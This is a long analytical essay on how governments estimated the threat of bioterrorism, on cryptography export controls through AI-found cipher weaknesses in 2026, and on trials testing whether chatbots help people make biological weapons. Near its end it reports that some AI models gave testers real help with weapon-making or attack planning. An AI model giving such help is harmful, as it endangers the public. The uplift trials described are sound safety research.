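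The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that the Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's second in command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A public threat estimate can therefore increase or reduce the threat itself.

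### The anthrax letters and the case for war

The anthrax letters of 2001 went to two senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 fell ill, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed until March 2005. The sender dated the notes 11 September and included slogans such as "Death to America" and "Allah is great".

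Investigators took until 2007 to trace the spores in the letters to a flask that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist, kept at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, and that his motive was to save the failing anthrax vaccine programme on which he had spent his career. The attacks did revive the programme, so the alleged motive is relevant to anyone who relies on experts for threat estimates. No court tested the case, and in 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The department had other evidence, including Ivins's unusual nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing.

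If the department is right, the letters showed what a leading specialist with a government laboratory could do, but almost nothing about al-Qaeda. In the early years, though, investigators could not say whether the sender was a state, a terrorist group or one person, and the government had to make decisions in the meantime. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center, the journalist Peter Bergen (2026) writes that the letters seemed to President Bush to show that terrorists were already using such weapons in the United States. The CIA then learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before the September attacks. Vice President Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit.

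Al-Qaeda had a real interest in chemical and biological weapons. Harmouch (2026) points out in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that US forces in Afghanistan found laboratories and writings on chemical and biological warfare, and argues that these finds refuted claims that the interest was theoretical or exaggerated. In *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, Leitenberg (2018) calls the biological part of the effort only "mildly serious". The group never had a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the man in charge was a former medical technician who had tested blood and urine for the Malaysian army. These accounts do not really conflict, since Harmouch's evidence is mostly about intent and Leitenberg's is about capability.

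One argument for invading Iraq was that even if al-Qaeda could not make such weapons, Saddam Hussein might give it some. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council and reminded his audience that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax had shut down the US Senate in 2001. This was true, and fair evidence of how much disruption anthrax could cause, but not of whether Iraq had any or would give it to al-Qaeda.

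The invaders found no stockpiles of biological weapons. According to Bergen, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. He adds that the war brought together some of Saddam's officials and al-Qaeda's followers, who formed a new group and built crude chlorine bombs. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the bomb makers, the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not.

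### Lists of organisms and a fund for medicines

American controls on pathogens predate the anthrax letters. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because possessing the bacteria was legal. A 1996 law required the health department to list dangerous organisms and toxins and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. After the letters, Congress extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that held listed agents had to register, and the FBI checked the backgrounds of their staff.

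The 1996 law told officials to consider how badly an agent would affect human health, how contagious it was, and whether vaccines or treatments existed. These criteria all concern the harm a release would cause rather than who might attempt one. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorted potential weapons into categories A, B and C on a similar basis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) cites this as an early example of an assessment that paid little attention to actual adversaries.

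This seems acceptable for a list, because a regulator can rank organisms by potential harm without knowing how likely an attack is. The greater weakness was that the controls mainly kept outsiders away from pathogens, whereas Ivins was an authorised insider. The government did not require closer, continuing checks on people who worked with the most dangerous agents until after a presidential order in 2010. By then, biodefence money had paid for new laboratories, so more people had the kind of access Ivins had.

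The Project BioShield Act of 2004 provided $5.6 billion over ten years for medicines. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches, so the government promised to buy the treatments. The Department of Homeland Security first had to determine that an agent posed a "material threat" to the population. For these decisions, analysts modelled how an agent would disperse under millions of combinations of wind, temperature and humidity. Leitenberg objects that these were not really threat assessments, because the analysts always assumed that the attacker had a high-quality product and did not discuss who could make or obtain one.

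That assumption leaves out producing the agent, which may be the hardest step. If a group had only a 1% chance of producing such an agent, assuming success would overstate the expected deaths per attempt a hundredfold. The assumption still makes sense for deciding how many doses to store, much as a design basis threat is enough to train a guard force, but it could not show that the stockpile was worth $5.6 billion.

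### The smallpox plan

Smallpox is the one case in which researchers published how likely an attack would have to be for a measure's benefits to exceed its harms. Vaccination campaigns had eradicated the disease by 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially kept the virus. Officials worried that other governments had secret stocks. The vaccine was effective but killed a small number of the people who received it, so vaccinating people before an attack would cause some deaths but could prevent a larger number if an attack occurred.

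*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) simulated several kinds of smallpox release, using data from European and North American outbreaks since the Second World War. If officials waited for an attack, then isolated patients and vaccinated their contacts, the model gave 300 expected deaths after an attack on a building and 54,729 after the worst attack on an airport. Vaccinating the country's health workers in advance would reduce those totals but would itself cause 25 deaths. It would save lives on balance if the chance of the building attack was above 22%, or that of the worst airport attack was above 0.2%.

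This is the break-even calculation from earlier, with deaths in place of dollars. Advance vaccination saves lives on balance when the probability of an attack times the deaths it would prevent exceeds the 25 deaths the vaccine would cause. The thresholds therefore imply that it would prevent about 110 deaths in the building attack and about 12,500 in the airport attack. The probability here is the chance of an attack during the several years that the vaccine protects people. If the protection lasts five years, the two thresholds come to about 5% and 0.04% a year. Vaccinating the public as well would raise deaths from the vaccine to 482, and Bozzette and colleagues favoured that only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

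The government's advisers had no such number to compare with these thresholds. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the CDC's vaccine committee had been told only that the risk was "low but not zero". That phrase could describe either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of the worst airport attack, and the model leads to opposite recommendations in the two cases. In June 2002 the committee recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. By October it had raised this to 500,000, on the grounds that about 5,100 hospitals might each vaccinate about 100 staff. Its chairman called this a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. White House officials had already suggested the same figure, and some people suspected that the committee had been pressured.

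President Bush announced the smallpox vaccination plan in December 2002. He said the government had no information that a release was imminent, but that hostile regimes might have the virus. Health officials understood that about 500,000 health workers would get the vaccine within 30 days, followed by up to 10 million health and emergency workers, and later by any members of the public who insisted. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 civilians had received it, less than 8% of the first target.

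The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) traces the collapse in vaccinations week by week. Clinics were vaccinating 3,000 to 5,000 people a week until late March 2003, when three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks. Later study found no more heart attacks than usual among vaccinated people, but doctors also reported cases of heart inflammation, which the vaccine was more likely to have caused. By the end of April the figure had fallen to a few hundred a week, and in August 2004 only five people were vaccinated.

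The scare explains only part of the low turnout, because the programme was already far behind its 30-day target. In two surveys in late 2002, 61% and 73% of health workers had said they were willing to take the vaccine. The Institute of Medicine blames the low turnout largely on the government's failure to explain why smallpox was an urgent danger. Health workers knew the risk from the vaccine, but nobody would tell them how likely an attack was. Secret intelligence may be enough to justify an order to soldiers, and the armed forces had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by the time the civilian programme, which relied on volunteers, stalled at about 38,000.

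The plan also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79% of local health agencies said it had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. Some clinics delayed childhood immunisations. A full break-even calculation would include these harms, which would raise the probability of attack needed to justify the plan.

### The official risk assessment

In 2004 a presidential directive ordered regular assessments of biological threats. The Department of Homeland Security completed its first large assessment in 2006, covering 28 organisms and toxins. Analysts used an event tree, with experts supplying many of the probabilities, and combined the result with casualty estimates for each kind of attack.

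The department had asked the National Academies to review the method. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models that were needlessly complicated and much more detailed than the data could support. The committee objected more fundamentally to how the department modelled terrorists' behaviour. Downes and Hobbs raised the same problem with nuclear event trees, whose fixed probabilities do not account for attackers adapting.

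In an invented case, experts think a terrorist would choose one disease 60% of the time and a second disease 40% of the time, and an attack with either would kill 1,000 people. The government then stockpiles a drug that cuts deaths from the first disease to 100. An event tree with fixed probabilities shows expected deaths per attack falling from 1,000 to 460. But an attacker who hears about the drug and can use either disease will choose the second, and expected deaths will stay at 1,000. If the second disease is much harder to use, the drug may still be worth buying, but the fixed tree cannot show whether it is.

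In a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies, the Department of Homeland Security disputed a recommendation that the committee had used to argue for discarding the 2006 assessment. It also complained that parts of the review went well beyond methods. In its public response, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, the department promised to adopt the criticisms it considered credible and substantiated.

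The committee warned in its report that bioengineering was now available to small terrorist groups and "even to deranged individuals". Although it had found errors in other people's estimates, it offered no probability of its own, and the failures of Aum and al-Qaeda gave its warning little support.

### A forecast with a date

In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Proliferation and Terrorism, set up by Congress, published *World at Risk*. The commission judged that, without decisive action, terrorists were "more likely than not" to attack with a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

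Hundreds of news reports led with the forecast. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the report, at more than 100 pages, never explained where the forecast came from, except to say that the commissioners had talked to many experts. The Arms Control Association reported that Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, also criticised the forecast. The Lugar survey was flawed, but it at least published the spread of its respondents' answers.

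No terrorist had killed large numbers of people with such a weapon by the end of 2013. The forecast made an exception in case the world acted decisively, but it is hard to argue that the exception applied, because when the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in January 2010, it gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. The forecast was also loosely worded. American law counts an ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction, and prosecutors used that law in 2013 against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. The commission was right by that definition, though it was plainly warning about something worse.

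As with the nuclear forecasts, the lack of an attack within the five-year forecast period is weak evidence. It favours a five-year chance of 1% over one of 50% by only about two to one. The 18 years since the report are stronger evidence. A 50% chance over five years is about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of no attack in those 18 years was only about 8%.

### Exaggeration, skill and the small number of attempts

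Leitenberg thinks the official estimates were inflated throughout. In his view, analysts after 2001 worked in an atmosphere of apprehension that "essentially fed on itself". In 2018 he judged the threat from terrorists to be very low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) makes a similar case against the commission. It argues that many exercises assumed unrealistic values for how a disease would behave and routinely ignored the difficulty of organising an attack. The Center also thought officials had misread the anthrax letters, since the spores seemed to have come from an American laboratory with capabilities far beyond those of any terrorist.

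Some of the best evidence for this view comes from governments that tried to make biological weapons. For her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the Soviet and American programmes, partly by interviewing people who had worked in them. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still had trouble moving work between sites. When managers sent the documents for an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there could not reproduce the weapon from them. They needed years and the help of experienced people from the older sites. Secrecy made this worse because it kept colleagues from sharing what they had learned.

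If trained staff with complete instructions and a state budget had this much trouble, a terrorist with a stolen document would probably have more. But the Soviet plant eventually succeeded, so a shortage of tacit knowledge slowed the work without making it impossible. The programme also aimed to produce weapons on a military scale, and a terrorist might settle for much less.

People who take the threat more seriously answer that hardly anyone has tried. Aum and al-Qaeda are the two best-known terrorist groups to have made a sustained effort. Two failures in two attempts are weak evidence about the chance of success, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. Danzig and his co-authors compared the situation to Russian roulette: many chambers prove harmless, "but some chambers are loaded" (quoted from a newspaper column by CNAS (2011), the think tank that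 published their study).

But the small number of attempts also lowers the risk. There have been two serious efforts since 1990, or about one every 18 years. If each had a 5% chance of causing mass deaths, the annual probability would be about 0.3%. Bergen suggests that there have been so few because terrorists tend to choose easy, reliable methods. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins. The comparison somewhat understates what anthrax can do, since some of the letters included instructions to take penicillin and the motive prosecutors describe did not require many deaths. Bergen's explanation of what most terrorists prefer is still convincing.

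Controls may also have deterred some people. Bleek reports that Aum avoided ordering dangerous organisms from legitimate suppliers, presumably because it feared that the police could trace them. Leitenberg says, however, that the cult ordered one harmless strain directly. In 1990, after police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, although the police had not been looking for a weapons programme. It did not return to biological weapons until 1992. This is decent evidence that law enforcement can cause delay, but it comes from a single group, and nobody can count the people whom controls deterred from ever starting.

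The final reply is that past failures reflect the tools people had at the time, and new technology could make attacks easier. If it doubled both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeded, the 0.3% in the example above would rise to about 1.1%. The Center for Arms Control accepted in 2010 that advances in biology might gradually bring such weapons closer to terrorists' reach, though it did not think that progress alone justified alarm.

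### Whether AI makes the old warning credible

In his article, Bergen accepts most of the sceptics' history. He describes the alarm after 2001 as hype and notes that even the Islamic State, which had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, managed only low-concentration mustard gas. Yet he concludes that AI and synthetic biology now make the danger feel like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype".

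Some of his evidence is about what AI can design. In August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, none of which can cause disease in people. In 2022 a drug-discovery model that a company had used to search for toxic chemicals generated thousands of candidates within hours, though nobody had shown that most of them could be made or would work. Other evidence is about how terrorists use AI. A researcher who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but none of this involved weapons of mass destruction. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), which also published Bergen's article, found limited evidence that generative AI had fundamentally changed terrorism.

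Bergen also argues that terrorists are often well educated and therefore able to use the new tools. In a study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and that engineering was the most popular subject. But Aum also had scientists, and they failed because they lacked laboratory skill. Bergen's argument therefore holds only if AI can supply some of that skill or make it unnecessary, which experiments with novices could test.

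He says he believes the warning this time because it comes from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in June 2026 that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. Their warning carries some weight because they know their own models better than any minister does, and because inviting regulation could cost their companies money.

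The executives' position in the industry is not enough to distinguish the new warning from the old one. Governments have also raised the danger, and Bergen cites a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on it. The earlier alarm was not purely political either, since specialists answered Lugar's survey and advised the commission. Industry leaders also have interests of their own. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful, and strict rules can be easier for large firms to bear than for small rivals. The June warning seems to come from a letter supporting compulsory screening of DNA orders, a rule that would fall mainly on the companies that make DNA. None of this shows that the executives are wrong or insincere.

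A better reason for Bergen's view is that outsiders can test many AI models for themselves, whereas in 2002 the public could not examine the intelligence on smallpox or Iraq. He cites a July 2026 test in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about these weapons. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave what the testers considered real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. Other researchers can repeat the test and dispute its scoring, regardless of who first raised the alarm. But the test measures only what models will tell someone, not whether that person could do the laboratory work, which is where Aum's scientists failed.

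## Controls on cryptography, from the 1990s to 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as missiles and tanks, and companies needed a government licence to sell it abroad. Americans could use any encryption within the country. Officials feared that terrorists and criminals would use encryption to hide their plans from wiretaps and carry out attacks that the police might otherwise have prevented. Most of the controls ended in 2000. In 2026, after AI models found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, the government reportedly asked AI companies to pause that kind of research.

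### What officials feared and what they could show

The munitions label dated from a time when soldiers, spies and diplomats were almost the only people who used ciphers. By the early 1990s banks and software companies wanted ciphers too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, advised on export licences and had an interest in keeping foreign traffic readable. The FBI worried more about losing the ability to wiretap at home. Its director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate in 1997 that unbreakable encryption would let drug lords, spies, terrorists and violent gangs plot with impunity, but he gave no probability for any particular harm.

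Officials supported the warning with individual cases. Ramzi Yousef, who organised the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, had encrypted files on his laptop describing a plan to blow up about a dozen American airliners. Aum Shinrikyo had also encrypted some of its records. These cases are good evidence that terrorists used encryption, but investigators were able to read the files in both. In Aum's case, the police found the key on a floppy disk. The FBI also told Congress that encryption had frustrated its court-approved surveillance 12 times in 1996, up from 5 the year before.

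In 1997 Dorothy Denning, one of the few academic computer scientists to support the government's plans, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, estimated that at least 500 criminal cases worldwide had involved encryption. They thought the number was growing by 50–100% a year. At those rates it would reach between 3,800 and 16,000 within five years. But in most of the cases they studied, investigators had got the evidence some other way. The argument for controls therefore depended much more on a forecast of growth than on harm that had already happened.

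### Spare keys and short keys

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip designed by the NSA. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government would split a copy of that key into two parts, giving one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury. During a call, the chip would send a block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect both parts of the chip's key, and use them to decrypt the call.

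The scheme was voluntary, so a criminal who knew about the spare keys could buy another product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a criminal could also defeat the chip itself. A receiving chip accepted the block of data if a 16-bit checksum was correct, and there are only 65,536 possible checksums. A user who tried random blocks would need less than an hour on average to find a false one that passed. The call would then have the full strength of the NSA's cipher, and the police would be unable to decrypt it. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it.

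The export rules instead limited the length of keys. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily get permission to export ordinary software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days. Trying every 128-bit key, a length American customers could already get, would have taken it about 10^20 years.

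Export limits were supposed to keep strong encryption from foreign adversaries, but anyone abroad could get it elsewhere. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The limits therefore did little to hinder a careful terrorist. Officials had a better argument about careless ones, since most criminals use whatever encryption comes with their telephone or computer. American companies were reluctant to maintain separate versions for home and abroad, so the limits helped keep strong encryption from becoming a standard feature even inside the United States, where it was legal.

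### The review, the lawsuit and the retreat

Congress asked the National Research Council for an independent review, which was published in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The 16-member committee included a former attorney general and a former deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen members had security clearances and heard the secret case for controls. They reported that the classified material mattered for particular operations but was not essential to the main policy question, which the public could reasonably debate without it. This was perhaps the committee's most useful finding, because people outside government had no other way to answer officials who said that anyone who saw the secret evidence would agree with them.

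The committee accepted that encryption would make some investigations harder. But encryption also prevents crime by protecting bank transfers, trade secrets and the systems that run telephone networks and power grids. The committee judged that wider use would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government leave domestic use alone, relax the export limits in stages, and try out spare keys on its own communications before promoting them to others. It also wanted the police to get more help adapting to encryption. Like the officials it was reviewing, the committee did not quantify the risk of a terrorist attack.

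Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government over an encryption program he had written. Officials had told him that he needed a licence to publish it, because putting it where foreigners could read it counted as an export. In 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. The government then changed its rules, so the case never produced a lasting appeals ruling.

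The rules that took effect in January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post open source code online if they notified the government. Besides the lawsuit, the government had faced heavy lobbying from software companies and a bill to relax the controls, which more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored.

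### What the controls cost

The Research Council's committee thought that the export limits cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales. The limits also left weak ciphers in software worldwide. To serve customers with export versions, websites had to support short keys, and many still did long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers found an attack, which they called FREAK, that let someone who could intercept a connection make some browsers and websites use the old export settings. More than a third of the encrypted websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, and breaking a site's key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. A related attack the following year, DROWN, also exploited export ciphers and threatened about a third of encrypted web servers.

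There is no public evidence that criminals did much damage with either attack, and website operators share the blame for leaving obsolete settings switched on for 15 years. But none of the officials who set the limits seems to have considered that they might make such attacks possible. The Clipper chip might have caused a worse problem had it succeeded, because its two stores of keys would have been a highly valuable target for spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese government hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached some of the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials then advised people in sensitive positions to use encrypted messaging apps.

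### Whether the feared harm came

For about a decade after 2000, there was little sign that encryption was hindering investigators. The FBI found no evidence that the hijackers of September 2001 had encrypted their emails. Congress had ordered the courts to report each year how often investigators met encryption in criminal wiretaps. The reports listed no cases in which it had stopped investigators from reading a message until the report for 2012, which listed four.

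The numbers then rose quickly, as phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default. In 2019 investigators encountered encryption in 464 wiretaps and could not read 438 of them, about 14% of the number courts approved that year. This may understate the problem, since investigators have little reason to seek a wiretap they expect to be useless. Encryption also hid messages in terrorism cases. In 2015 two gunmen attacked an event in Garland, Texas, and wounded a guard before the police killed them. James Comey, then the FBI director, said that one of them had exchanged 109 messages with a terrorist overseas that morning, and that the bureau could not read them.

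So Freeh was right about the direction but badly wrong about the timing. The wiretap figures measure how often encryption got in the way, but not how many cases failed as a result, since the police can also use informants, location records and seized phones. Even so, the wiretap figures may be the most reliable available. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had overstated the number of locked devices it could not open. It had been telling Congress and the public that there were nearly 7,800, but the true number was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000. Outsiders could not find the mistake because only the FBI had the records.

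### Attacks found by AI models

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, though nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should resist such a computer. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its researchers had used a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to attack HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. The announcement also described a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

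The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, equivalent to removing 26 bits from a key, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could test the claim easily because the attack ran within hours on a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it was a subtle gain in speed. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the claim people take it to prove.

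On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on lattice problems being hard to solve. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are large enough.

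At the sizes people use, the new method is far slower. An invented example shows how a method can be faster on large problems but slower on smaller ones. Suppose that an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 4,096 the new attack takes far fewer steps, 2^2,304 against 2^4,096, but at n = 256 it takes far more, 2^1,024 against 2^256. The NIST standards keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and gain strength by using more components.

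Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent specialists according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. The group estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. It expected the attack to improve but did not know whether improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and making ciphers easy to replace.

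*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a post by Ryan (2026) for the security firm Trail of Bits the next day, also concluded that the algorithms did not break lattice cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

### A warning without the evidence

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems "currently in use", but did not say which. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

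Many people assumed that the NSA meant the lattice papers. The trade press article *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as a response to them. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from those papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer had learned of the discovery through classified channels and would not name the algorithms.

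Cryptographers had to guess, and several suspected P-256, an elliptic curve (a type of equation) used in a common form of encryption, partly because the NSA had dropped it from its recommendations in 2015. According to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, slightly more than half of the website certificates issued in November contained a key based on P-256. On 4 December Google announced that from mid-March its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning before sites with such certificates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also began to abandon P-256, though it said it had no inside information.

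The guess may be right, and the change would be sensible anyway, since a quantum computer would break P-256 too. But the vagueness caused alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and that by the end of the week a US official was telling reporters that people did not need to hoard food. A bank can learn little from "not immediate" and "not widespread", just as doctors learned little about smallpox from "low but not zero".

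Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans.

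The following day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a more worrying account. It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This sounds quite different from their public statement, but the two are compatible, because an attack is not an immediate threat if nobody has yet used the computing power it requires.

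### The request to pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The companies' statement did not mention a pause, and the AFP news agency took it as a sign that their tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

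The case for a pause is serious. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. If nobody develops an attack, nobody can steal it. Replacing vulnerable systems will also take years. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they have a working attack.

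*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography, and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure that gives defenders time to respond before a dangerous finding becomes public. But she argues that people trust a cipher because it has survived determined attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume dangerous findings will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

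The companies' account supports her second point. If two rivals found weaknesses separately within months, a third laboratory with similar models could probably do the same. A pause would then protect the public only while foreign laboratories remained behind, and it would have to last until about 2031 to cover the government's deadlines. During the pause, defenders would not learn which other ciphers were weak. The fear of theft is harder to dismiss, but it is mainly a reason to secure the findings better, and perhaps to stop short of a complete attack once researchers have shown that a cipher is unsafe.

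### Who could check the estimates

In the 1990s the government tried to control products whose underlying mathematics was already public, so outsiders could test much of its case for doing so. They could count foreign competitors, build a machine to break short keys, or buy a Clipper telephone and look for flaws. They could not see the classified intelligence, but the Research Council's members with security clearances reviewed it on their behalf. In 2026 the object of control is knowledge of a flaw. This knowledge is far easier to keep secret while few people have it, but like the published weights of an AI model, it cannot be recalled once it is out.

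Because Anthropic published the HAWK attack and the lattice papers, outsiders could test the first within hours and assess the second within days. No independent group has publicly reported on the withheld weaknesses, which outsiders cannot test. Members of Congress also lacked information. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two of them asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption. A committee like the one in 1996, with security clearances and permission to publish its conclusions, could at least say whether the danger is roughly as large as the NSA suggests.

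Secrecy may not last long. According to thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone briefed on the lattice papers posted the title of one in scrambled form the day before the papers appeared, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning.

The NSA's advice to change ciphers is easier to trust than the FBI's warnings were, because the NSA breaks foreign codes and could have benefited from keeping quiet about a weakness. The case for the advice also doesn't depend much on the secret finding. Organisations already had to replace the same kinds of encryption because of quantum computers, so if the NSA has exaggerated, they will mostly have done necessary work early and in more of a hurry. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST now plans to retire the older standards faster but has given no dates. A pause in research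 is closer to the export limits of the 1990s, because if the estimate behind it is wrong, defenders lose time and gain little.

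## Tests of whether chatbots help people make biological weapons

Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether AI chatbots help people make biological weapons. Most of these trials measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with a chatbot than a control group that uses only the internet. The first controlled trials used written tasks and found no statistically significant uplift. By 2025, the best models outscored specialists on written virology tests, and novices who used them did far better on such tests than novices who did not. But when 153 novices worked in a laboratory that summer, those with chatbots completed the core tasks no more often than those without.

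### The first written trials

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers who ran the exercise concluded that chatbots would make "pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. But every group had a chatbot, so nobody could tell how much the students would have found with a search engine.

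RAND, an American research institute that often works for the government, was more cautious. Its preliminary report that year, Mouton's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, warned that models could produce worrying text but left the practical effect for later research. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results in January 2024 under the same title. Twelve teams of three researchers each played attackers in one of four scenarios, including one in which a doomsday cult sought global catastrophe. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

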